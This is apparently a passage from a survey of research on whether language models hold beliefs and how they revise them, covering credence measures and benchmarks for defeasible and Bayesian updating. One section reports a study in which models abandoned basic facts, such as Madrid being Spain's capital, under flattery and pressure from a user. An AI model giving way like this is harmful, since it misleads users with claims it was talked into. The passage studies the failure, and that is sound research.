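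Further training can change this by rewarding true answers, which gives the model's internal states the added function of being true. Choosing the original training text for its truth or connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has a gap, because human raters reward what they believe is true, which may be false.

They divide models in the same way when they consider coherence. Internet text is full of contradictions, so a model whose only task is to match it does not need to be consistent. A model that aims at truth does, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

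To extend this to degrees of confidence, Hofweber and colleagues need a definition of credence, or strength of belief, for a language model. They take the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities the model gives to every reply that assents, such as "yes" or "indeed". They do the same for replies that dissent, and leave out evasions and refusals:

credence in *p* = assent ÷ (assent + dissent)

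If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to assenting, 0.2 to dissenting and 0.2 to changing the subject, its credence is 0.75.

A standard argument then supports the norm that credences in *p* and in not-*p* should add up to 1. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in each. If we score each credence by its squared distance from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), a lower total means greater accuracy. The model's total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not *p* is true, while credences of 0.5 in each would have scored 0.50. The incoherent pair is therefore less accurate in both cases, and a model that aims at accuracy has reason to avoid it.

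It is hard to judge whether a model meets the norm. Suppose a model is trained first to predict contradictory text and then to be truthful. If it gives contradictory answers, it may be failing to be truthful, or it may be predicting the text correctly. The definition also covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, so it would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

Hofweber and colleagues also argue that norms for updating on new evidence do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what evidence would be for a system without perception. This is less convincing now that models run experiments and read the results. Hofweber and colleagues say that people get evidence from what others tell them as well as from perception, and a laboratory result in a model's context can provide evidence in much the same way. They are more convincing when they describe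 editing a model's parameters as something done to the model rather than a response by it.

### One number behind sixteen answers

A credence measured with a single question may depend on how the question is worded. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead treat a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly, and check whether that quantity predicts what a model will do.

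Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields. In the first, the models judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and judged whether a given player was a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

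Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three were questions about how likely the claim was, to be answered with a number, on a five-point verbal scale or with one of five ranges. The other 13 required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these included no standard for deciding, and the other 12 covered four standards, each expressed in three ways. For example, a model might have to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least a third. The same standard could be expressed by making a missed case twice as bad as screening someone healthy, or by offering a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Anyone who maximised the expected payoff would switch from no to yes at the same probability in all three versions.

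Smolin and Wilder assigned each case one hidden number between 0 and 1. They required that a higher number always make a "yes" decision more likely, because without a restriction like this, a single number could encode any pattern of answers. They fitted the relationship between the number and the answers on some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred the number from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

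For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and explained roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. Less capable models did much worse, and their decisions were only loosely related to the hidden number. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the method also worked on a field or a framing of the decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it. Framing a decision as a bet often made weaker models more reluctant to say yes, but such effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

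Smolin and Wilder conclude that talk of belief was not necessarily useful for early models but is useful for highly capable ones. But they ordered the models by capability, and the weaker ones include small models such as Google's Gemma 3 4B, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of age.

For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the full set of answers. This is convenient for anyone measuring belief by asking for a number.

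In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's belief stays the same from one run to another. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The facts of the case did not change, so the model's own text was changing its belief.

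Smolin and Wilder say they use "belief" in a purely predictive sense, and that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. A good example for the sceptic is a clinic's risk calculator, which would do very well on the kidney cases if it had a few rules for turning scores into decisions. The main results also measure only coherence, and Tim's beliefs about being Superman were coherent too. The hidden number must vary with something in the patients' profiles, but it could predict the decisions just as well if it varied with the wrong things.

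### Basic commitments under pressure

Smolin and Wilder asked for each decision separately and did not argue with the answers. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) studied what happens to a model's most basic commitments in a long, hostile conversation. They define core beliefs as commitments on which many others depend, and they expect a reasoner to keep these even when it cannot answer an argument against them.

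In one study, a user tried to talk language models out of five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The study tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. The user appealed to friendship, argued that a model cannot check its training data, and used the model's earlier concessions against it, but never offered evidence against a claim. Every model gave way on at least one claim. The earlier models typically did so within three to eight turns, and some accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after agreeing that friends trust each other. Some of the newer models rejected such appeals and gave way only after longer arguments about whether they could know anything.

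These results show that the failure occurs, but not how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so in any run. They did not test people with the same conversations. They also counted a model as giving way whether it endorsed the false claim or only suspended judgement. The argument that a model cannot check its sources is a general sceptical argument about the model's reliability, and philosophers have no agreed reply to such arguments. Suspending judgement in response may be a mistake, but it is a smaller mistake than asserting that the Earth is flat because a friend asked.

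Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five claims did not function as core beliefs under these conditions, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs at all. On Flores's account, giving way to an appeal to friendship is a response to pressure rather than evidence, but a tendency to please the user could be masking a real capacity to respond to evidence. Unshakeable commitments would not have been better evidence of belief either. Sokol and colleagues draw partly on Wittgenstein's idea of background certainties, which are not open to ordinary doubt, and Flores suggests that a fully rigid commitment might be a certainty of this kind rather than a belief. A model that believes the Earth is round should resist flattery, but some possible evidence should be able to change its mind.

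### Asserting and believing

Most tests of language models rely on what the models assert, so it matters whether their assertions express beliefs. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences of this form, attributed to a speaker called Robin. Overall, the models found them more acceptable than contradictions and less acceptable than ordinary sentences, as people do. The models also responded to context as well as wording. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, models that reasoned before answering accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often, but they accepted an ordinary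 sentence only 6 points more often in the same setting.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether these judgements came from reasoning about Robin's state of mind. They described 12 situations and had each model rate how likely Robin was to say the sentence in each. Separately, they had the model suppose that Robin had said it and rate how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about the speaker should give matching answers, but most of the models did not. With reasoning switched on, the models rated some situations as ones in which Robin would not say the sentence, yet still treated 27 to 58 per cent of those situations, depending on the model family, as possible explanations of her saying it. Some families mentioned Moore in most of their written reasoning, which suggests that they were recalling a rule about the paradox, although written reasoning is an uncertain guide to how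 a model reaches its answer.

The experiment implies that a model's competence with the word "believe" is weak evidence about its own beliefs. It does not show that the models assert things they do not believe, because it concerned Robin's beliefs rather than the models' own.

### A behavioural sense of "belief"

Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that believing a claim requires acting accordingly as well as sincerely endorsing it. For a language model, that might mean recommending the right patients for screening or choosing a sensible follow-up experiment. This suggests a thin, behavioural definition of belief. A system believes a claim, to some degree and in a given context, if that degree of confidence predicts its answers and choices across differently worded questions. The definition must include context because a model's own reasoning can shift its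 belief.

A risk calculator might have beliefs in this sense, and so would Sheryl. The definition is therefore too generous as a theory of belief, but it is useful for testing because it does not assume that evidence can change a belief. A tester can establish what a system believes in this sense, then alter the evidence and see whether the belief changes. If Helton or Flores is right, the result also bears on whether the state was really a belief.

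## Tests of withdrawing a conclusion when it is defeated

The simplest way to alter a reasoner's evidence is to add a defeater. A tester lets a model reach a conclusion, supplies a fact that removes the support for it, and asks the question again. To check for stability as well, the tester needs to add irrelevant facts.

### The student and the library

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built an early test of this sort, called Belief-R, from a task that psychologist Ruth Byrne gave to people in 1989. A model reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. In one version, the model then reads a third sentence, that she will study late in the library if the library stays open. Most people given this sentence answer that she may or may not study late,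 because the library might close. In the other version, the third sentence is that she will study late in the library if she has some textbooks to read. This gives her a second reason to go without weakening the first, so the conclusion should stand.

Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models and averaged each model's accuracy on cases where the answer should change with its accuracy on cases where it should not. Even the best scored only about 50 per cent, which is what a model would score if it always changed its answer or never did. Most of the smaller models almost never changed their answers. The larger ones did so more often, but those that did well when a change was needed tended to do badly when it was not. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference.

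The test has a weakness, because it asks what *necessarily* follows. Read literally, "if she has an essay to finish then she will study late" allows no exceptions, so the original conclusion still follows whether or not the library is open. Human annotators supplied the answer key, and Wilie and colleagues kept only the questions on which at least four out of five agreed, about 65 per cent of the total. A model that sticks to its conclusion may have missed a defeater, or it may have read the first sentence literally.

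*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) tested seven models on generalisations such as "birds fly". Their answers were unstable, shifting after a supporting example, "owls fly", and even after an irrelevant remark, "lions have manes". Because the subject matter is familiar, a correct answer that penguins do not fly doesn't show whether a model has made an exception to the rule or remembered a fact about penguins.

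### How DERELAB builds a conversation

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses invented names such as "Kitylu" and "Deraw" to keep models from answering by recall. A program generates the names from the letter patterns of real words and discards any that are English words. No model can have learned in training that Kitylus are heavy, so it has to work from the rules in its context. The properties are ordinary, such as being made of titanium.

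The program puts the names into a graph it has already drawn. Arrows in the graph link objects to properties and properties to other properties. Some arrows are default rules, which generally hold but allow exceptions, and others block a rule for a particular object. The program turns each arrow into an English sentence, gives the model some of the sentences as background, and reveals the rest one at a time.

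Suppose the background rules are that red objects are generally cubic, cubic objects are generally heavy, and heavy objects are generally kept on low shelves. The Kitylu is red, and the question is whether it is kept on a low shelf. A short conversation might then go like this:

| New information | Correct answer | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | yes | |
| The Kitylu is cubic | yes | strengthens |
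| The Kitylu is an exception to the rule that cubic objects are heavy | no | weakens |
| The Kitylu has a smooth surface | no | none |

After each update, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to the main question. In conversations about default rules, it also labels the update as strengthening, weakening or not affecting the support for the conclusion.

A second program, the resolver, computes the correct answer from the sentences revealed so far. It discards everything that does not lie on a path between the object and the property, then works outwards from the object, settling each property before any that depend on it. A direct statement about the object overrides whatever the rules imply about it. When two rules conflict, the more specific one overrides the other, so a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds. If neither is more specific, the answer is "unknown", much as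 Pollock's OSCAR accepted neither of two equally reliable witnesses. Support carries through to the end of a chain of default rules unless something blocks it.

The harder conversations have chains of 10 to 20 properties, several objects, and irrelevant updates worded like the relevant rules. Some include two experts, one more reliable than the other. The less reliable one may report that a link in the chain is broken, after which the other supplies a rule that bypasses it. The model should withdraw its conclusion and then restore it. Other conversations concern inheritance, in which kinds of object take on the properties of broader kinds. When the kinds form a branching tree, an exception on one branch should not affect the others. The full set has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions.

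Sadhu and colleagues also gave seven models the same problems with real names, such as "mandolin", instead of invented ones. With default rules and unbranched inheritance, the differences were mostly small and in both directions. With branching trees, all seven models did better with real names, by between 2 and 24 percentage points. Unfamiliar names therefore do not explain the main results, which concern default rules, but they may have made the branching-tree problems harder.

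### Supporting and defeating updates

Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its working before it answers. They instructed every model to output only the answer word. Most of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, ran without a reasoning mode, so they had nowhere to write out their working.

The main comparison uses only turns on which the model's previous answer was "yes". It sets the model's accuracy when the next update supports the conclusion against its accuracy when the next update defeats it. These are some of the results for default rules:

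| Model | Correct after supporting update (%) | Correct after defeating update (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 55 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 88.1 | 87.3 | 1 |

Sadhu and colleagues call the gap confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. But the gap could also come from a general tendency to answer "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would score 100 per cent after supporting updates and 0 per cent after defeating ones, and GPT-5.1's scores are fairly close to that. The comparison includes only turns that follow a "yes", so it cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

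Not all language models fail in this way. Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model from Google, answered correctly after nine in ten defeating updates without extended thinking. Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba, almost closed its gap when it could reason before answering. It also became less accurate after supporting updates, so part of the change came from saying "yes" less readily.

GPT-5.1 would have done very well on a test of stability alone. In the branching trees, it switched to a wrong answer after only about 1 per cent of irrelevant updates, while the small Llama-3.1-8B did so after about a third of them. Llama-3.1-70B had a different weakness. When a conclusion had already been defeated and a further negative-sounding update changed nothing, the model labelled the update as weakening the conclusion 84 per cent of the time. This suggests that it was responding to words like "not" rather than to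 their place in the argument.

### Whether the wrong answers were "yes" or "unknown"

GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95 per cent of the defeating updates as weakening the conclusion, but gave the correct new answer after only 20 per cent of them. This appears to be receptivity without reactivity, as in a person who disowns a prejudice but still holds it. Sadhu and colleagues describe the pattern as knowing without outputting.

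Sadhu and colleagues normally had the model answer the main question first and label the update second, so its label could simply follow from its answer. They then reversed the order for six models, but not for GPT-5-mini. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at labelling defeating updates fell from 97 to 26 per cent, and that of Qwen3-32B without extended thinking fell from 80 to 41. Much of these models' apparent recognition of defeating updates had depended on answering the main question first. The gap between supporting and defeating updates remained, and for some models it grew. Qwen3-32B's rose from 67 to 82 points, and another Gemma model, which had shown no gap, now had one of 26 points.

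A more basic doubt is whether the answer key is correct. Once the Kitylu is an exception to the rule about cubic objects, the rule gives no reason to think it is heavy. But nothing implies that it is light, or that it is kept anywhere other than a low shelf. The exception is an undercutting defeater, which on Pollock's account leaves open whether the Kitylu is on a low shelf. "Unknown" is then a sensible answer, but the answer key has "no".

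The instructions do not explain how to choose between "no" and "unknown". "No" is a fair answer to their question, which is whether the information *supports* the hypothesis. The general form of the resolver would return "unknown" for a property that had lost its only support. A separate rule covers default chains, and Sadhu and colleagues describe the correct revision as a change from "yes" to "no".

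It therefore matters whether GPT-5-mini's wrong answers were "yes" or "unknown". Sadhu and colleagues write that such models went on answering "yes", but their appendices don't count the wrong answers by type. Their other figures suggest that GPT-5-mini's wrong answers were mostly "unknown". In stretches of conversation where the correct answer had changed by the end, GPT-5-mini wrongly finished with the answer it had started with only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 48 per cent for Qwen3-32B without extended thinking. A model that kept answering "yes" after four in five defeating updates would probably have done so more often.

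The number of turns each model contributed to the comparison supports the same conclusion. A turn is included only if the model's last answer was "yes", so a model that keeps answering "yes" tends to contribute more turns. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B without extended thinking each contributed about 2,500. Gemma-4-31B, which usually revised, contributed about 2,000, and GPT-5-mini about 1,850. This evidence is weaker because the number also depends on how readily a model first says "yes".

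The instructions for the inheritance problems do define "no", as the answer to give when something explicitly blocks inheritance for the object in question. GPT-5-mini was correct after 99.7 per cent of defeating updates in these problems, and GPT-5.1 after 71 per cent. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the simpler updates, but the clearer instruction explains it at least as well.

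GPT-5-mini is therefore a doubtful example of receptivity without reactivity. It probably withdrew its conclusion most of the time and lost marks for not asserting the opposite. Some of Llama-3.1-70B's errors may be of the same kind, since Sadhu and colleagues report that it often answered "unknown". GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B without extended thinking are better examples, because the same figures suggest that they often kept saying "yes". Counting how often each model gave each answer would settle the question.

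### What should remain after a belief goes

In the AGM model, the main formal theory of belief revision, dropping a claim and accepting its opposite are separate operations. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the model in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, it represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything they logically imply. Contraction removes a belief from the set. Expansion adds one and removes nothing. Revision adds one and removes enough of the others to avoid a contradiction. Contraction is the appropriate response when a conclusion is undercut, but revision may be needed when it is rebutted. DERELAB requires "no" after an exception, which in effect requires revision where contraction would be enough.

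The model builds revision out of the other two operations. To revise a set of beliefs *K* by a new sentence *p*, the reasoner first removes not-*p* and then adds *p*:

*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Six basic postulates say what the result must be like:

- Closure: the new set contains everything that follows from it.
- Success: the new set contains the new information.
- Inclusion: the new set contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new information together.
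- Vacuity: if the new information does not contradict the old beliefs, the reasoner adds it, with its consequences, and gives up nothing.
- Consistency: the new set is free of contradictions, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- Extensionality: two logically equivalent pieces of information lead to the same result.

Success is the most controversial of these postulates, because it requires a reasoner to believe whatever it is told. Later versions of the theory let a reasoner reject an input, for instance if it conflicts with a protected core of beliefs. Anyone testing a model on the original postulates has to stipulate that the new information is true.

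Recovery is a disputed postulate about contraction. Under this postulate, a reasoner who gives up a belief and later takes it back regains all the original beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns from a friend that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source says that Cleopatra did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader should again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

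The friend's remark is an undercutting defeater, and the model goes wrong because it keeps no record that both beliefs came from the same book. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, lists among the standard criticisms that the belief set does not record whether the reasoner derived a belief from others.

Whether someone should give up a belief can depend on how they came to hold it. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe should still believe that Ms Smith will vote for it, but Bob should conclude that she will not. A tester who knows only what a model believes therefore cannot always tell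 what it should believe after learning something new. DERELAB avoids this problem by putting all the reasons in the context.

*AGM-Bench* tested seven language models on 2,400 artificial scenarios, checking most of the postulates above and a requirement that unrelated beliefs stay the same. All seven models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they regularly changed more than they had to and lost beliefs that the new information did not affect. Over several revisions in a row, they also kept using information that the scenario had retracted. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster over a series.

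These models readily accept new information, which is compatible with GPT-5.1's failure to withdraw its conclusions in DERELAB. A model can accept that the Kitylu is an exception, which is all that Success tests, and still fail to work out that this removes the reason for thinking it is on a low shelf.

### Training models to update, preserve or ignore

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity between "no" and "unknown" by asking a model to list every hypothesis that the evidence still allows. In the two tasks of its benchmark, BeliefTrack, the model has to find a hidden rule about triples of numbers or find the fault in an electrical circuit from instrument readings. A program computes the correct list after each piece of evidence.

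Suppose a model has to identify a hidden rule from three candidates: the numbers ascend, their sum is more than 10, or the largest exceeds the smallest by at most 5. It is first told that (3, 8, 1) does not fit the rule. The sum is 12, so this rules out the second candidate. It is then told that (−1, 7, 8) does fit, which rules out the third and leaves only "the numbers ascend". Next, the model is told that the first report was wrong and (3, 8, 1) fits after all. Those numbers do not ascend, so the model has to drop its only remaining hypothesis and bring back the one about the sum. If it is then told that (4, 5, 6) fits, it should keep that hypothesis, because the sum is 15.

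Xu and colleagues measure three failures: not revising a list after a correction, changing the list when new evidence is redundant, and changing a correct list because of irrelevant text, such as an appeal to authority or a remark about time pressure. They ran each problem three times and counted it as failed if the model failed in any run, so their failure rates are higher than the chance of an error in a single run.

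They then trained two small models by reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely when they earn a reward. The reward here was the overlap between the model's list and the correct one: the number of hypotheses on both lists divided by the number on either. For comparison, they also tried detailed instructions for keeping track of the evidence. These are the failure rates of one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on the number task:

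| Version of the model | Failed to keep (%) | Failed to update (%) | Failed to ignore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 |
| Untrained, with detailed instructions | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 |
| Trained on number rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 |

Training reduced all three failures together, so the trade-off in Belief-R between updating and holding firm is not inevitable. The model got better at ignoring irrelevant text even though its training included none. It also improved on the number task after training only on circuits, which suggests it had not just memorised one kind of puzzle. Its scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge hardly changed.

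Xu and colleagues also investigated the causes of the failures by interrupting the untrained model at various points and having it rank all the hypotheses. Sometimes it ranked a correct hypothesis first but still left it off its list. This is closer to receptivity without reactivity than GPT-5-mini's result, because the correct list does not depend on how one reads the word "no". In other cases, the correct hypothesis fell in the ranking. For example, after a correction, a hypothesis that should have come back tended to stay near the bottom.

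The two tasks are far tidier than most real problems, because the list of hypotheses is complete from the start and the format makes clear which statements are evidence. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter so strictly might ignore a user's legitimate corrections when they are mixed with emotion or uncertainty.

### Arguments with many parts

In BeliefTrack, each piece of evidence either fits a hypothesis or rules it out. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests models on arguments that attack and defend one another. It uses ASPIC+, a formal framework in the tradition that Pollock helped found. In this framework, an argument can attack another by rebutting its conclusion, undercutting the step that leads to that conclusion, or undermining one of its premises. In the red wall case, denying that the wall even looks red would be an undermining attack.

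The benchmark has 1,440 problems of twelve types. In some, the model has to work out which claims survive, or find where the support for a defeated claim fails and what defeats it. In others, it has to construct something, such as an addition to the argument that reinstates a defeated claim. A symbolic program checks every answer. Deveci and colleagues recomputed the results with a separately written program, and no reported overall score changed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

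The best of the 18 models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4 per cent of the problems at its highest reasoning setting. When it had to find what had defeated a claim, its answer was completely correct only 57.5 per cent of the time, though it averaged 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit. A strong model can therefore be mostly right about why a claim failed and still omit a defeater or identify the wrong step, which matters to anyone who wants to repair the argument.

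Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using the checking program to supply rewards. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. Most of this gain came from constructing arguments, where its success rate rose from 24.4 to 80.0 per cent. On analysing arguments, the rate rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent. Evidently, a model can learn to rescue or defeat a claim without becoming equally able to judge which claims stand.

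The training did not improve the model's score on Belief-R, which was 49.9 per cent before and 49.6 after, and in both cases the model almost never revised a conclusion. Before training, it already scored 92.8 per cent on BoardgameQA, a test in which the text states the rules and their order of priority. It can work out what follows from an exception when the text states it. The library problem does not state that the student cannot study there if the building is shut. The model has to supply that fact and then work out whether the first sentence was meant to hold without exception.

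## Tests of how far confidence moves with evidence

In the last section's tests, new information either overturned a conclusion or left it in place. Most evidence is less decisive and should change a reasoner's confidence only partly, by an amount that can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

### Two ways back to the same number

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Then:

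posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a fifth of the walls in a building are red, and a witness says that the wall in one room is red. She calls 90 per cent of red walls and 10 per cent of other walls red, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Her report raises the odds that the wall is red from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 0.69.

Now she admits that she guessed without looking. A guess of "red" is equally likely whatever the colour of the wall, so the likelihood ratio of her statement is 1, and the probability goes back to 0.2. Suppose instead that she did look, but an equally good witness, who has not spoken to her, says that the wall is not red. His statement has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, so the odds fall from 2.25 to 0.25, and the probability is again 0.2.

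The admission is an undercutting defeater and the second witness is a rebutting one, but both bring the probability back to 0.2. The difference appears only when further facts emerge. If the admission turns out to be false, because the witness did look, the probability should return to 0.69. Where two witnesses disagree, it should return to 0.69 if the second turns out to have been guessing, but drop to about 0.03 if the first was, because only the testimony against a red wall is left. A model that answers 0.2 in both cases may have understood all this, or it may have learned that confidence returns to its starting point after bad news. A tester has to add one of these further facts to find out which.

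Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, had two older OpenAI models answer science and trivia questions after reading explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. On the science questions, GPT-3.5-turbo's average stated confidence was 0.85 with no evidence and 0.84 with these explanations, as if it had given them a likelihood ratio of 1. But its accuracy rose from 67 to 85 per cent, so it must have changed many of its answers to match them. The average doesn't show this change because the model stated its confidence in whatever answer it gave. If a model drops an answer it held at 0.85 for another that it holds at 0.84, its confidence in the new answer has risen from 0.15 at most. Some of the movement may have been reasonable, since a vague memory is some evidence. The models did worse with explanations taken from unrelated questions. These should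 have changed nothing, but they lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence on the science questions to 0.71.

### BayesBench

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of shifting answers by fixing the options in advance. They adapted a 1960s psychology experiment in which people watched someone draw chips from one of two bags and estimated after each draw which bag the chips came from. They tested seven open-weight models, three from Meta's Llama 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. All seven are from 2024 and well behind the best current models.

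After each piece of evidence, the model answered a multiple-choice question, and Samanta and colleagues measured the probability it gave to each answer letter. They repeated every question with the options in rotated positions so that any bias toward the letter A would cancel out.

The first task is to estimate an unknown quantity. A program flips a coin 100 times, with a chance of heads of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the model predicts the next flip. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the exact answer is:

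probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After 3 heads in 10 flips, the exact answer is 4 ÷ 12, or about 0.33. The prompt includes the running totals, so the model does not have to count. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Those from smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while those from larger models often went far past the exact answer towards 0 or 1.

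Samanta and colleagues describe the larger models as over-updating. Their results may have another explanation, because they told the models to predict the next flip and reply only with A or B. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the best prediction is heads every time, so a model could estimate the bias perfectly and still put nearly all its probability on one letter.

That cannot be the full explanation, because the way the flips were divided into messages also affected the error. With the same hundred flips, the smallest Qwen model's average error was 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 points with ten per message and 18 points with all hundred in a single message.

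The second task adds a prediction that depends on a hidden fact. Samanta and colleagues used real film ratings to construct four types of viewer, each making up between 12 and 42 per cent of users. The model is given each type's average ratings for 50 films, with labels in place of the titles, and then one user's ratings one at a time. It must identify the user's type and predict how that user would rate another film. The exact posterior for each type is its share of users multiplied by the probability that such a viewer would give each of the ratings so far, rescaled so that the four results add up to 1.

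The table shows the average distance between each model's probabilities and the exact ones. A distance of 0 means the two sets are identical, and 100 means they do not overlap at all.

| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
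| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models were better at working out the type of user and worse at giving the right probabilities for the new rating. Samanta and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between inferring a hidden quantity and using it. Some of the difference between the models' probabilities and the exact ones was unavoidable, because the exact calculation used each type's full spread of ratings while the models were given only averages. The second column is also open to the same doubt as the coin results, since a model that picks the most likely rating will be far from the exact spread however well it infers the user's type.

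Better evidence for the gap comes from a variation in which the prompt stated the model's best guess about the user's type. If the model had already been using that guess, stating it should have made no difference. Several models predicted the new rating more accurately when the prompt included it, though the gains were modest and uneven.

In the third task, the evidence comes through a person who may distort it. One version uses posts about personal disputes, and its main finding is a bias towards the person telling the story. In the other, a simulated patient describes symptoms accurately, exaggerates them, plays them down or insists on a self-diagnosis, and the model judges how urgent the case is. Evidence in ordinary language has no exact posterior, so Samanta and colleagues compared the answers with the urgency labels in a medical dataset. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest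 models gave a probability of about 0.8 to the patient's true reporting style, but errors about urgency stayed roughly level as the symptoms accumulated. Again, several models improved when the prompt repeated their own guess about the patient. Even with accurate patients, the models misclassified between 54 and 95 per cent of the "urgent" cases, often as emergencies.

### Poker hands and fresh news

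In two-player poker, an opponent's bets are evidence about their hidden cards. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs about an opponent's hand with two kinds of exact calculation, one using only the cards and the other also taking the opponent's actions into account.

The model put the probability of a weak, or "trash", poker hand at 17 per cent, when the correct figure was 66 per cent. Ilanyan and Jain call this base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is before seeing any specific evidence, and most poker hands are weak. To justify moving from 66 to 17 per cent, a reasoner would need evidence more than nine times as likely to appear if the hand were not weak as if it were.

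The model's updates were also three to six times too large and correlated with the correct updates at only about 0.06. Ilanyan and Jain use the term "belief inertia", partly because the beliefs stayed closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions, but that difference was tiny, and "inertia" is an odd name for updates this large. More importantly, the model moved by about the same amount whether the evidence was strong or weak.

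Unlike poker odds, the probability of an election result or a product launch can't be calculated exactly. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) therefore compares changes in models' forecasts with changes in the combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The researchers matched 203 yes-or-no questions from the site with news items to make 1,613 pairs. Six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, gave a forecast before and after seeing each item.

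They chose this over the eventual outcome because the outcome does not show how much the news should have changed a forecast. If a credible rumour makes a product launch 70 per cent likely, 70 per cent is the right forecast whether or not the launch takes place. Scoring against the outcome would favour a model that jumped to 100 per cent because of the rumour and happened to be right.

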